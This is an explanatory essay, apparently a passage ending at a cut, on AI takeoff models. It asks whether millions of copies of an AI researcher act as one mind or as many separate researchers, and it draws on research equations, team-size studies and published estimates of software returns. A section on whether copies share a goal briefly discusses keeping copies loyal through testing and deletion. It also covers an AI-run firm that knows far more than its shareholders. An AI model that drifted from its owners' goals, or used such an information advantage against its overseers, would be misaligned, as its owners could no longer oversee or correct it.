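# Do copies of an AI researcher work as one giant researcher? Shared knowledge, coordination costs and takeoff models

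## How takeoff models count researchers, and why human teams lose output as they grow

AI takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. Takeoff models forecast how long that period will last. AI companies already use AI systems to write code, analyse research papers and generate training data. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers what would happen if later systems ran the whole development cycle, from framing research questions to testing the next model. Better AI would then mean better AI researchers, and this feedback loop is the reason to expect unusual progress. Part of the debate concerns a narrower case called a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating through better software alone while the stock of chips stays fixed.

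A trained AI model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, which store what it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough chips can run many copies of the model, also called instances, at the same time. All copies share the same weights, but each has its own context, the text and data it is currently working with, which other copies can't see unless a person or program passes it on. Two copies of an AI researcher therefore start with the same knowledge but may know quite different things after a few hours of work.

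Once one AI researcher exists, a great many copies can soon follow. It is less clear how much a million of them would speed up research. Most takeoff models count copies as if they were people and apply a discount for parallel work that economists estimated from human research.

### The research equation

The central equation of these models comes from the economics of growth. Charles Jones introduced it in 1995 to describe total factor productivity, the output that an economy gets from a given quantity of labour and capital, and other economists have since applied it to computer hardware, farming and medicine. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, fitted it to several kinds of software. With R for research effort, it reads:

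dA/dt = δ R^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology. For AI software, it measures efficiency, meaning how much research work a fixed number of computer operations yields. The left-hand side, dA/dt, is how fast A improves. R is the research effort at a given moment, usually a count of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

The exponent β is the idea difficulty, or how fast improvements get harder to find as technology advances. Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate, δ R^λ A^(−β). With the same researchers, the growth rate halves each time A doubles if β is 1, and each time A quadruples if β is 0.5.

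The exponent λ is called the parallelization penalty, although a lower λ means a heavier penalty. With λ = 1, progress speeds up in proportion to the number of researchers, so a hundred make progress a hundred times as fast as one. With λ = 0.5, a hundred make progress only ten times as fast as one, and a million only a thousand times as fast, so each of the million adds on average a thousandth of what a lone researcher would.

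Human data do not establish which value of λ is right, so the value used in a takeoff model is closer to an assumption than a measurement. Sequeira and Neves (2020), in *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, pooled the published estimates and found an average of around 0.2, at which a hundred researchers work at only 2.5 times the pace of one, and a million at about 16 times. They also found some publication bias, and higher values in studies that measured research effort by labour. Erdil and colleagues describe a deeper problem, which is that a measure of research effort should at least explain the past better than assuming the number of researchers makes no difference (λ = 0), and often no available measure does.

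The constant exponent is also a modelling assumption. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses the same function but also offers an alternative in which growth depends on the logarithm of the number of researchers. Under this alternative, going from a hundred researchers to a million triples the growth rate, whereas a constant exponent of λ = 0.5 would multiply it by a hundred.

Automation adds the feedback, because R then depends on A. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* works through the simplest case. AI does all the research, and the stock of computing power, c, stays fixed. A gain in efficiency lets the same chips do more research work, so R = cA: double A, and the effective number of AI researchers doubles with it. Putting cA in place of R gives

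(1/A) dA/dt = δ c^λ A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the one before. If λ is smaller than β, each doubling takes longer, even though the AI keeps getting better. If the two are equal, A grows exponentially. Economists call the ratio r = λ/β the returns to software research, and progress accelerates exactly when r exceeds 1.

In that case, A becomes infinite in the equation after 1/((λ−β)g) years, where g is the initial growth rate. Nothing real becomes infinite, but the formula gives a rough sense of the timescale. If λ is 1, β is 0.8 and efficiency initially grows at a continuous rate of 100% a year, the formula gives five years. If λ is 0.5 instead, the ratio r drops from 1.25 to 0.625, and growth slows over time rather than exploding.

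The ratio also has a meaning that one can look for in history. It is the number of doublings of software efficiency per doubling of cumulative research effort, and when effort grows at a steady rate, efficiency ends up growing r times as fast. Published estimates for software fall on both sides of 1. They fix only the ratio, however: λ = 0.5 with β = 0.4 gives the same r as λ = 1 with β = 0.8. And they come from human researchers. If copies of an AI escape the losses that held those people back, an r measured on people is too low for copies; if copies lose more, it is too high. (Epoch AI adds a separate warning. The simple model has thinking as the only input, and if progress also needs computing power for experiments, the model overstates the case for an explosion.)

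### What holds human teams back

λ is one number, but the losses behind it have quite different causes, and copies of an AI need not share them all.

When economists say that researchers step on one another's toes, they usually mean that researchers duplicate work. Benjamin Jones (2008) included this effect in a model of invention in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*. In the model, each inventor has ideas less often as more inventors join the same specialty, at a rate proportional to L^(−σ), where L is the number of inventors in the specialty and σ lies between 0 and 1. The group's total output is L times that rate, so it grows as L^(1−σ), which is a parallelization penalty with λ = 1 − σ.

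People can avoid duplication by talking to each other, but talking takes time. A group of n people contains n(n−1)/2 possible pairs, which is 45 for 10 people and 499,500 for 1,000. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, made this kind of problem famous in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), with the rule that adding people to a late software project makes it later. According to *Brooks's Law*, an entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, the rule holds because the gain from splitting work among N programmers grows in proportion to N, while the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of N.

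With any positive λ, one more researcher always adds something, but if coordination costs grow with the square of the number of researchers while the gain grows only in proportion to it, output peaks and then falls. If every pair used up one per cent of one person's output, a group would do best at about 100 people, with half its effort going into coordination, and at 201 people it would produce nothing. Real organisations avoid this by limiting who talks to whom. A strict hierarchy of 1,000 people needs only 999 links, though messages then pass through several people and lose something on the way.

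Brooks also considered a team of three that falls behind schedule and gets reinforcements. The newcomers need training, the manager has to redivide the task, and testing the whole system takes longer because more separately made parts have to fit together. Brooks concludes, in a passage reproduced in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*, that the product would be poorer and later than if the manager had kept the original three and moved the deadline. The argument concerns late additions to a tightly connected piece of software, when there is no time left to make up for the time spent on training. It does not show that a research field with twice as many people achieves less over twenty years, and Brooks called the law an "outrageous oversimplification", as Wikipedia's *Brooks's law* notes.

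Some research also can't be divided, because each step needs the result of the one before. A project's serial depth is the number of steps that must follow one another. Twenty week-long experiments that each depend on the previous result take twenty weeks with one researcher or with a thousand. The other 999 can still add something by trying different lines of research. A constant λ fits this pattern badly. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI has argued that limits on dividing, coordinating and recombining work may put a ceiling on progress.

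### The burden of knowledge

People and copies differ most clearly in training. Benjamin Jones starts from the fact that nobody is born at the frontier of knowledge. People can transfer a machine to a new owner quickly, but not what they know, so each new inventor has to learn it from the beginning, at a limited speed. As knowledge accumulates, inventors can study for longer or master a narrower field, and narrow specialists need colleagues. Jones gives the example of the microprocessor. Ted Hoff had the idea and developed it with Stan Mazor, but neither knew how to turn their architecture into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin to do it.

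Jones looked for the same pattern in 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999, and found the birth dates of some 56,000 inventors by matching names and zip codes with public records. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, with increases in all 36 technological categories. Inventors' age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Inventors who worked alone became about 6% less likely per decade to change fields between one patent and the next.

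Jones also looked at knowledge more directly, estimating how much lay behind a patent by counting the patents it cited, the patents those cited, and so on. In fields where this count was higher, teams were larger and solo inventors changed fields less. Surprisingly, the age at first invention was about 29 in almost every field. Jones explains this with a model in which inventors in fields with more to learn narrow their expertise instead of studying longer. The inventors with known birth dates were not a random sample, and none of these figures directly measures how much effort learning takes. But the trends are steady across technologies and types of employer, and they fit the theory well.

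A copy of an AI model doesn't have to learn the field first. It starts with everything that training put into the weights, and the thousandth copy needs no more training than the second. But it lacks the context of the particular project, such as which approaches have failed and why the code looks as it does. Brooks's newcomers lacked the same context, however well educated they were.

A good part of the advantage belongs to β in the research equation, not λ, because in Jones's model the growing burden of knowledge slows growth in much the same way as ideas becoming harder to find. Researchers who escaped that burden might have a lower β as well as a higher λ, and either change raises r.

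### Large teams, small teams and incentives

Larger teams may also produce a different kind of result. In *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (2017), Wu, Wang and Evans examined more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The total had passed 65 million by the time *Nature* published the study in 2019, according to the project's web page, *Small Teams Disrupt*.

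The study relies on a disruption index, which uses later citations to judge whether a piece of work displaced what came before it or built on it:

D = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

N_F is the number of later works that cite the paper but none of its references, N_B is the number that cite both, and N_R is the number that cite its references but not the paper. The index runs from −1, when all of these works cite both the paper and its references, to 1, when all of them cite only the paper.

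As teams grew from one member to fifty, disruption dropped by 70% for papers, 30% for patents and 50% for software. A solo author was as likely as a team of five to write a paper in the top 5% by citations, and 72% more likely to write one in the top 5% by disruption. Large and small teams often work on different problems, so Wu and colleagues also compared papers that the same author wrote in larger and smaller teams, and controlled for the papers' content. Nearly two thirds of the effect remained. The pattern held in about 90% of disciplines. The consistent exceptions included engineering and computer and information technology, which makes the result harder to apply to AI research. Wu and colleagues point out that these fields publish mainly at conferences, while their database covered only journal papers.

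Part of their explanation concerns incentives. A large team needs steady funding and success to pay its bills, and it may have more reputation to lose by failing. This fits well with their finding that, among papers from 2008 to 2012 that acknowledged grants from large government agencies, small teams were no more disruptive than large ones. Perhaps answering to a funder makes teams of any size cautious, or perhaps cautious reviewers pick cautious proposals. Either way, this loss comes more from careers and budgets than from headcount.

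Researchers now seriously dispute whether small teams are more disruptive. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2024), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, controlled for changes in citation practice and found that disruption rose by only 0.09 standard deviations between teams of 2 and teams of 25, which they regard as noise. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index*, replied that this result came from counting only five years of citations. Readers take longer to discover small teams' papers, and the advantage of small teams reappeared with ten or more years of citations.

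In October 2026, Huang and Xie observed in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive* that larger teams cite more references. A longer list mechanically lowers a paper's disruption index, because later papers that cite it are more likely to cite one of its references too. When Huang and Xie deleted references at random until teams of all sizes had lists of similar length, the trend reversed and larger teams came out as more disruptive, even with thirty years of citations. Larger teams also scored higher on a new index that compares a paper with one reference at a time, with averages of 0.19 for single authors and 0.25 for teams of ten or more.

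Lin, Yang and Wu replied within the month, in *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science* (2026), that nearly every paper counts as disruptive under the new index. Of 107 Nobel Prize-winning papers that the old index classes as developing earlier work, the new one classes 106 as disruptive. They also found that among papers with equally long reference lists, larger teams were still more likely to produce strongly developmental work. Their criticism of the new index is convincing, but it does not explain why the old index's result reverses once the lists are equally long. For now it would be unwise to base a forecast on the claim that small teams produce more disruptive work.

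Even a settled answer would not give a value for λ, because disruption is a property of a single paper, while λ concerns the total progress that a given number of people make. The citation figures are slightly more relevant. A team of ten was only 50% more likely than a lone author to write a highly cited paper, not ten times as likely, which looks like a heavy penalty for team size. But authors divide their time among several papers, and an author list does not show how much time each person spent on a particular one.

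### Three meanings of "one giant researcher"

Copies have the same training, can pass each other notes and code, and have no careers to protect unless somebody gives them something similar, so several of the losses seen in human teams might shrink or disappear. This is why some people suggest that a million copies would work like one giant researcher. The phrase "one giant researcher" has at least three meanings.

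On the speed reading, N copies equal one researcher working N times as fast. That researcher does N days' work in a day, so the whole right-hand side of the research equation is N times as large, which is the same as setting λ to 1. This is a strong claim, because speed also shortens work that has to happen in order. A researcher a thousand times as fast would finish the twenty weeks of dependent experiments in under four hours if the experiments also ran faster, but a thousand ordinary researchers would still need twenty weeks. The speed reading therefore holds only if copies avoid duplication and coordination costs and their work has little serial depth.

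On the quality reading, N copies equal one researcher who is more able than any single copy. The group might see a connection that no member would find alone, however long they worked. This reading does not correspond to any particular λ, because R measures the number of researchers and not their ability. A forecaster who accepts it still has to decide how much faster an abler researcher makes progress, and the human estimates of λ don't help with that.

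On the redundancy reading, N copies have only the ideas of one researcher, so extra copies add little. If a thousand copies had to choose the next experiment, most would choose the same one. λ would be close to zero even though the copies would coordinate effortlessly.

With β at 0.8, the speed reading gives r = 1.25 and an accelerating takeoff. The redundancy reading gives an r near zero, so growth slows with each improvement. Both readings start from the fact that copies have identical weights, which may make them easy to coordinate but may also make them think alike. Evidence for one reading doesn't necessarily bear on the others. If a hundred copies finish a large programming job in a hundredth of the time, that supports the speed reading for jobs that divide easily, but those copies might still all have the same idea about what to build next.

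## The view that copies amount to one mind

The podcast interviewer Dwarkesh Patel has made one of the boldest cases for treating copies as one mind, although he writes about companies rather than research. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), which he developed with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes a hypothetical company in which AI systems do every job, from answering customers to running the firm. He thinks people who picture future AI as a very clever assistant overlook advantages that come only from having many copies. Patel is only 25% sure that such firms would work roughly as he describes, so his essay is more useful as a full statement of the view than as a forecast.

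### A firm made of copies

Google has few engineers as good as Jeff Dean and Noam Shazeer, and Patel begins by asking what it could do with a million AI workers of their standard. Much of what such engineers know is tacit, meaning they can act on it but couldn't write it all down. When they leave, their successors may need years to acquire it. Every copy of an AI worker would start with the original's tacit knowledge. The company would also pay for training only once, however many copies it made, so it could afford to teach the original far more than any human employee could learn. It could also copy a whole small team that worked unusually well together.

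Copying alone gives the company many excellent workers, which a takeoff model could enter as a larger R. They would become one mind through what Patel calls merging. A human chief executive knows a large company mainly through meetings and filtered reports. Patel imagines replacing Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, with "mega-Sundar", a large central model that sends out smaller, specialised copies of itself and takes back what they learn. The copies might send written summaries or their own internal numerical representations, or engineers might edit the central model's weights directly. AI systems can already write summaries, but a summary leaves out whatever its writer couldn't put into words. Editing weights might preserve more, but it would be much harder because engineers would have to know which numbers hold a particular lesson.

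Patel expects that a firm with copies of one model in every job, and a centre that learns from all of them, would look from outside like a "unified intelligence". An insight in one department would reach all the others immediately and in full.

Patel's argument needs both the speed reading and the quality reading. He argues that larger populations have historically produced ideas faster, and that millions of AIs would have many more chances to invent something. Having more copies helps only if their contributions add up, as they do on the speed reading. The quality reading applies to Mega-Sundar, a single model. Patel suggests that Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computing for it, so that it could analyse every line of the company's code or compare a thousand strategies before a decision.

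Some of the essay's details fit the single-mind view less well. Patel wants everything in the firm to follow from one coherent vision, but a company whose managers all think alike would probably make fewer of the lucky mistakes that he counts among the sources of innovation. In a footnote, he also suggests that copies may do better to communicate in discrete symbols than in raw internal representations, because compressing a thought can turn it into an insight. If that is right, complete sharing is not always best.

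### 2,500 years of learning in a day

Jacob Steinhardt's *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) describes "GPT-2030", a hypothetical language model with the abilities and computing resources he expected by 2030. It forecasts that the model will do 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning in one day, and people sometimes quote this forecast in forum discussions of shared weights. Steinhardt credits the argument about learning to Geoffrey Hinton.

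This view relies on how AI models learn. After a batch of examples, a training program calculates a small change to each weight that would have improved the model's answers. This set of changes is called a gradient update. Each copy of a deployed model could produce an update from its own conversations, and a central server could average the updates and apply the result to every copy. Every copy would then learn from all the copies' conversations.

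To estimate how many copies could learn at once, Steinhardt starts with GPT-3, a model from 2020. Training it took about 3.1 × 10^23 operations. Producing one token, which is a word or part of a word, takes about 3.5 × 10^11 operations, so the same amount of computation could produce about 9 × 10^11 tokens. Steinhardt estimates that humans think at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens. At that pace, a person would need about 3,400 years to think through that many tokens.

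For 2030, he assumes 33,000 times as much training computation. Under a standard scaling rule, the best model size grows with the square root of training computation, so the amount of work that one training run's computation could pay for also grows with the square root, or about 180-fold. He multiplies by a further four because GPT-3 was too large for its training budget. This gives 2.5 million years of work, which Steinhardt lowers to 1.8 million, mainly because developers may run short of text to train on. (The growth factor he settles on, about 100 instead of 180, gives nearer 1.4 million, but the difference hardly matters for what follows.)

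If the training run lasts 1.2 years, the same chips can afterwards run 1.8 million / 1.2 = 1.5 million copies at human speed. Steinhardt rounds this down to a million. In one day, a million copies gather a million days of experience, or 2,740 years, which he rounds to 2,500. He checks the number of copies against ChatGPT's use in January 2023, when 13 million daily users were requesting perhaps 50,000 person-days of text a day. Twenty times as much use would be a million person-days.

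The forecast therefore measures how much experience the copies gather, but it is less clear how much they would learn from it. A person in the 900th year of study could build on the previous 899. A million copies that share updates once a day all use the same weights until the next update, so none can build on what another has just learned. Hourly updates would give them 24 rounds of learning a day, each drawing on about 114 years of experience. The copies also wouldn't choose what to study, because users would decide what to ask them.

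Steinhardt expects little loss because developers routinely train on batches in the millions, and because research on the noise in gradient updates predicts almost no waste below a certain batch size. This is good evidence that updates from copies doing similar work combine well, but it doesn't establish whether the same is true for copies with very different jobs.

Steinhardt's claim about learning requires the copies to act almost like one sped-up researcher, since he holds that a million copies would learn almost a million times as fast as one. He makes a weaker claim about work, that copies can quickly do whatever people can divide among them. He doesn't say how much research can be divided this way.

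Steinhardt also describes a way to trade copies for speed. An operator can replace k³ copies with a single copy that runs k² times as fast by spreading each calculation over more chips, and he thinks this works until the single copy is at least 100 times as fast. With k = 10, a thousand copies become one researcher who thinks a hundred times as fast. This is the same return as λ = 2/3, because 1,000^(2/3) = 100, and it requires no shared memory or cooperation. Within that range, a company whose copies coordinated badly could use this trade instead, although faster thinking would not make experiments run faster.

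### Emulations, superorganisms and copy clans

The idea is older than language models. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considered "uploads", software models of particular human brains, which he later called emulations or ems. A copy of an upload could start work at once, without upbringing or professional training. Three decades before Patel, Hanson suggested that people might copy successful teams together, as "team families". But he thought that a large family of copies might do worse in creative trades, because its members would think more alike.

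His later book, *The Age of Em* (2016), describes an economy of such workers. Employers train one em and then make many copies. Temporary copies, called spurs, do most of the work. They start at the beginning of a working day and end or retire when it is over. This cuts costs by a factor of two or three, but the workers lose the chance to learn from their tasks. Hanson's account does not depend on any of the three readings of "one giant researcher". His ems are separate workers who cost little to train and trust their fellow copies. He even expects em firms to put more effort into coordination than human firms do, and em teams to combine different styles of thinking.

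*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) goes further and describes a superorganism, a group of related emulations willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Its owner could save an emulation in its most productive state, rested and alert, and start a fresh copy from that state for every short task. If a task needed background knowledge, one emulation could learn it first, and the owner could then save and copy that emulation. This would solve the problem of Brooks's newcomers, because each new worker would already know the project. It also suggests that copies of an AI can start with context if someone copies it along with the weights.

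Shulman says that such methods might multiply output severalfold, but only once. In the research equation, a one-time gain raises δ but does not change λ. He expects more from experiments in education. The superorganism would try different teaching methods or software changes on thousands or millions of copies, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. On this reading, the advantage is in quality, since the copies' joint effort goes into making an abler individual. The copies' knowledge does not have to be merged, but the returns from adding copies diminish quickly. If their results followed a normal distribution, the best of a thousand would on average be 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a million only 4.9. Most of the progress would have to come from repeating the process over many generations.

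Shulman's paper concerns emulated humans. His January 2010 talk, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, applied the idea of superorganisms to intelligent software in general. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) covered both kinds of mind and added a reason why copies should understand each other well. People misunderstand one another because they connect the same words to different concepts, and copies would have nearly identical concepts. Minds could also exchange skills directly, to the extent that a skill forms a self-contained module.

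Sotala points out that the indivisible parts of a task limit the gain from more processors, and he doesn't rely on the speed reading. He suggests that extra parallel hardware might instead give a mind something like a larger working memory, which is again closer to the quality reading. He adds that perfect cooperation, better communication and skill transfer all depend to some degree on how easily minds can be understood and modified, a question he leaves open.

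Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats collective superintelligence as a separate category. His definition, reproduced in the forum wiki entry *Collective superintelligence*, describes a system of many smaller intellects whose combined performance "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system" across many general domains. The definition specifies how well the group performs but not how its members combine, so a very large and well-run crowd could qualify. Bostrom thought that a group might eventually become a single mind, as in the quality reading, if its members became integrated enough. He also imagined a billion copies of a program that regularly synchronise their databases, so that each knows what all the others learned in the past hour.

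*AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month takeoff scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, includes a similar device. In early 2027, a fictional company called OpenBrain gives its models a memory made of internal numerical representations instead of text. By the end of the year, in the branch of the story where the company keeps racing, copies of its latest model share a more advanced memory bank and work together far better than people can through speech and writing. The shared memory helps to sustain the takeoff, which also depends on individual copies being very able and fast. But the copies don't amount to one researcher sped up in proportion to their number. In September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of an earlier model, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Algorithmic progress is also only about 50 times as fast as before, because the company lacks the computing power to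 run enough experiments.

### Which human costs would disappear

People who hold the one-mind view expect some of the losses in human teams to vanish and others only to shrink.

| Loss in human teams | What they expect | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Training newcomers | Vanishes | Copies start with the original's skills, and a saved state can include knowledge of the project |
| Loss of tacit knowledge | Vanishes | The knowledge stays in weights or saved states when a copy stops running |
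| Conflicting incentives | Vanishes within the group | All copies have the same goals |
| Misunderstanding and slow communication | Shrinks | Copies have the same concepts and may exchange more than text |
| Duplicated work | Shrinks | A central model can notice when two copies attempt the same thing |
| Serial depth | Remains | Faster thinking shortens each step, but the steps still have to follow one another |

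Patel is more optimistic about communication than the table suggests, and expects almost no misunderstandings. But the recipient still has to process every message, however accurately it is transmitted. If a million copies each sent a central model 500 tokens a minute, it would receive 720 billion tokens a day. Either the central model reads all of it, which takes more compute as the number of copies grows, or the copies summarise their work and leave things out.

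Averaged weight updates would largely avoid this problem. Each copy would process its own experience, and the combined update would be the same size for a thousand copies as for a million. If coordination takes a fixed share of each copy's time, it lowers δ but not λ, because doubling the copies still doubles the output. λ falls only if that share grows with the number of copies. Shared learning therefore matters more than fast messages to the interpretation about speed.

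A central model could stop two copies from running the same experiment, but it could not make them think of different ones.

### Do the copies share a goal?

One objection to this view is that it assumes the copies share a goal. Its proponents reply that an AI's owner can arrange this. Shulman proposes testing a saved emulation in staged situations and inspecting its software until its loyalties are clear, then working only with copies of it. Because experience might still change a copy's values, each copy would agree to be deleted after a limited time and replaced with a fresh one. Sotala adds that designers might build minds with no self-interest, especially if many copies existed and the loss of one hardly mattered to their shared purpose. Such minds would have no reason to leave the work to others, as members of large human groups often do because their own contributions make so little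 difference.

Patel likewise thinks that copies of the chief executive would have no private interests that conflict with the firm's. But he expects a worse conflict with the shareholders, who would know as little as they do now while the AI knew everything about the company. That conflict matters a great deal for who controls such a firm, but less for how fast the firm could work.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a blog post replying to Shulman, Hanson grants that copies of one highly trained em would coordinate a little more easily, but argues that even minds with perfectly matching values can coordinate badly. For example, two copies that both want a program to work can still make incompatible changes to it. Hanson thinks property rights, contracts and trade would achieve most of the gains Shulman describes more easily. In *Cooperate or Specialize*, he adds that industrial societies had to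 suppress strong family clans, even though their members cooperated well, because clans favoured relatives and discouraged people from moving to new jobs. He expects future organisations to be just as wary of clans of copies.

Hanson's most serious criticism for a research organisation concerns Shulman's use of fresh copies to keep values stable. When the owner deletes a copy, whatever it learned but did not pass on is lost. If copies keep running and adapt to different tasks, their values may drift apart, and they may be hard to combine into a single mind with all their skills. A version chosen for its average performance could be much worse at each task than the specialist in that task. The owner therefore has to give up either some learning or some certainty that the copies share a goal. Patel's central model would avoid this choice, but only if it can absorb what very different copies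 have learned without losing much of it.

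## The view that copies count as many separate researchers

Most takeoff forecasts treat each copy as one more employee, who adds about as much as a human colleague of the same ability would, rather than as part of a central mind or superorganism. This is mainly a practical choice, because everything forecasters know about how research effort improves software comes from human researchers, and they can apply it to AI only if they can say how many human researchers a copy equals.

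In Forethought's March 2025 report on automated AI research, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson assume AI that could take over any remote research job at a leading AI company. They estimated that the chips used to train a frontier model in 2025 could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected this number to reach many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top researcher, the company would in effect employ millions of them.

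They also warn that the first fully capable systems might need thousands of seconds of thinking to do what an expert does in one second. Ten million of them would then do only as much work as a few thousand people, although later efficiency gains would increase their output.

### A toy model with equal copies

Eth and Davidson explain the feedback loop with a toy model in which progress consists of papers. Each copy writes one paper a month. After enough papers, efficiency doubles, so the same chips can run twice as many copies.

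Suppose the first doubling takes two papers, and each later doubling takes three times as many as the one before. The first three doublings then take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If each doubling instead needs only 1.5 times as many papers as the last, they take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. This infinite series adds up to eight months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. The dividing line between the two cases is a factor of 2, which corresponds to r = 1.

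In this model, copies never repeat each other's papers. If twice as many copies wrote only 1.4 times as many new papers (λ = 0.5), the second doubling in the explosive example would take 2.1 months instead of 1.5, and progress would slow in that example too.

For the real world, Eth and Davidson use estimates of r from human research, which assumes that copies would lose as much to duplicated work as people do.

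### Published estimates of r

Epoch AI produced most of the estimates that Eth and Davidson collected. They calculated the last one in the table themselves.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | Efficiency of chess programs |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | Efficiency of programs for a common type of optimisation problem |
| Computer vision | 1.4 (5th to 95th percentile: 0.8 to 2.4) | Computing power needed to train image-recognition models, and the number of researchers in the field |
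| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | Amount of data a system needs to learn a task by trial and error |
| Language models | At least as high as computer vision | A preliminary analysis |
| Boolean satisfiability | 3.5 | Efficiency of programs that test whether a logical formula can be true |
| Algorithms in general | About 4 | Median efficiency gain of 28% a year, against growth of about 7% a year in US programming jobs and computing degrees |

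Eth and Davidson consider the computer vision estimate more relevant to frontier AI than those for chess, linear programming, reinforcement learning and satisfiability, but its range still includes 1. They urge extra caution about the figure for algorithms in general. Every estimate in the table misses some of the effort behind a field's progress, because it is based on a count of the people in that field alone and researchers borrow from other fields. Language models, for example, use residual connections, a design feature that owes much to work on computer vision. If the uncounted effort grew more slowly than the counted effort, the true r is higher than the estimate.

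OpenAI's growth suggests a lower value of r for language models. Between 2022 and 2025, its spending on computing power grew at a continuous rate of about 130% a year and its staff at about 85%, while the training efficiency of language models improved at about 110%. If computing power makes up two thirds of research effort and staff the rest, total effort grew at about 115% and r was slightly below 1. With the stock of chips fixed, only the staff third could grow, and r would fall to about 0.3.

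Eth and Davidson lean towards higher values of r because the estimates they collected focus on efficiency and miss other gains. Better prompting, fine-tuning and tools multiply the gains from better training algorithms, and software progress also gives AI new abilities. They think each of these could double r, and their best guess is between 1 and 4. They lower this to between 0.5 and 2 for a software intelligence explosion, because researchers with a fixed stock of chips can't run ever larger experiments. They conclude that an explosion is reasonably likely but far from certain.

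### From a range to a forecast

Davidson and Thomas Houlden worked through these adjustments one at a time in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). In their model, software doubles whenever an improvement is as useful as running twice as many copies, so even a gain in ability counts as extra copies.

They start from the computer vision estimate of r, which is 1.4. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training. They then lower r to 3 because computing power for experiments is fixed. They lower it again to 1.7 because past researchers could also pick easy improvements each time larger computers became available, which a fixed stock of chips rules out. They also expect returns to worsen as software approaches its limits, which leaves a median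 of 1.2, and they use a range from 0.4 to 3.6.

Davidson and Houlden's reduction of r from 4 to 3 looks too small by the standards of their own model, which gives computing power for experiments the same weight as research labour. If computing power had grown only as fast as the number of researchers, stopping its growth would halve r to 2, and the remaining steps would then bring it to about 0.8. They chose a smaller reduction because they think the most important experiments are nearly as large as the biggest training runs, and companies could never run many more of those even as their computing power grew. That argument is reasonable, but whether r ends up above or below 1 depends on it.

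Davidson and Houlden include a penalty for parallel work and separate the number of copies from their speed. They define full automation as replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable copies that each think 30 times as fast. With λ = 0.6, 30 times as many researchers do about 7.7 times as much work. Labour is only half of the input, so the pace of progress rises with the square root of this figure, a factor of 2.8. Faster thinking avoids the penalty, so it contributes the square root of 30, or 5.5. Together the two make software progress about 15 times as fast.

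Davidson and Houlden got similar or higher numbers from other methods. They used answers from five AI researchers, who on average expected a speed-up equivalent to 10 times for software when asked about the total, and 28 times when asked about separate sources of it. Davidson and Houlden settled on a more cautious range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8.

The resulting forecast is about a 60% chance that software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. These are years of progress from software and computing power combined, at recent rates. Most of the compression comes from the initial jump in software progress to eight times its former pace. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software, so this jump alone yields four years of overall progress in one year. At their median values, each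 doubling of software at first takes only about 3% less time than the one before.

This forecast hardly uses λ to represent the advantages of being copies. Davidson and Houlden vary λ but hold r to the historical evidence, so a simulation with a higher λ also has a higher β. They therefore never simulate what the one-mind view predicts, that copies duplicate less work than people do while new ideas stay as hard to find as before. They do mention that copies might work better in large teams by sharing their internal activations, the numbers a model computes while it thinks. But they count this as one of the improvements still available before software reaches its limits, worth perhaps a factor of 3 to 10.

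With a constant λ, the simulation also sets no limit on how many copies can usefully work at once, which is the basis of Phil Trammell's objection. In an online discussion, one of the model's authors conceded that this is unrealistic for literal copies, but argued that most of the "copies" in the later stages stand for greater ability, which might keep helping after more copies no longer do. That defence moves the model some way towards the quality reading, though its unit is still a separate researcher.

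### Feedback from the rest of the economy

A forecast confined to software leaves out what AI might do for other kinds of research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, modelled a network of research sectors in which progress or automation in one makes researchers in others more productive. Besides this feedback loop between sectors, the model includes an economic one, in which higher output funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

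Duplicated work makes explosive growth harder to reach in a model of this type, because each additional researcher adds less, which weakens every feedback loop that passes through research. But software no longer has to overcome diminishing returns by itself, so an explosion can still happen when r for software is below 1. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors produced a singularity, meaning infinite output in finite time, within six years. Davidson and colleagues also found that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if task automation advances fast enough.

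Toby Ord is more sceptical in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He argues that growth towards infinity in finite time is harder to achieve than recent models inspired by economics suggest, and that growth can be faster than exponential without ever reaching such a point. Much depends on how long each cycle of the feedback loop takes. More copies would not automatically shorten the cycle, because if each generation of AI needs a new training run, extra researchers still have to wait for that run to finish.

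### Duplicating one engineer

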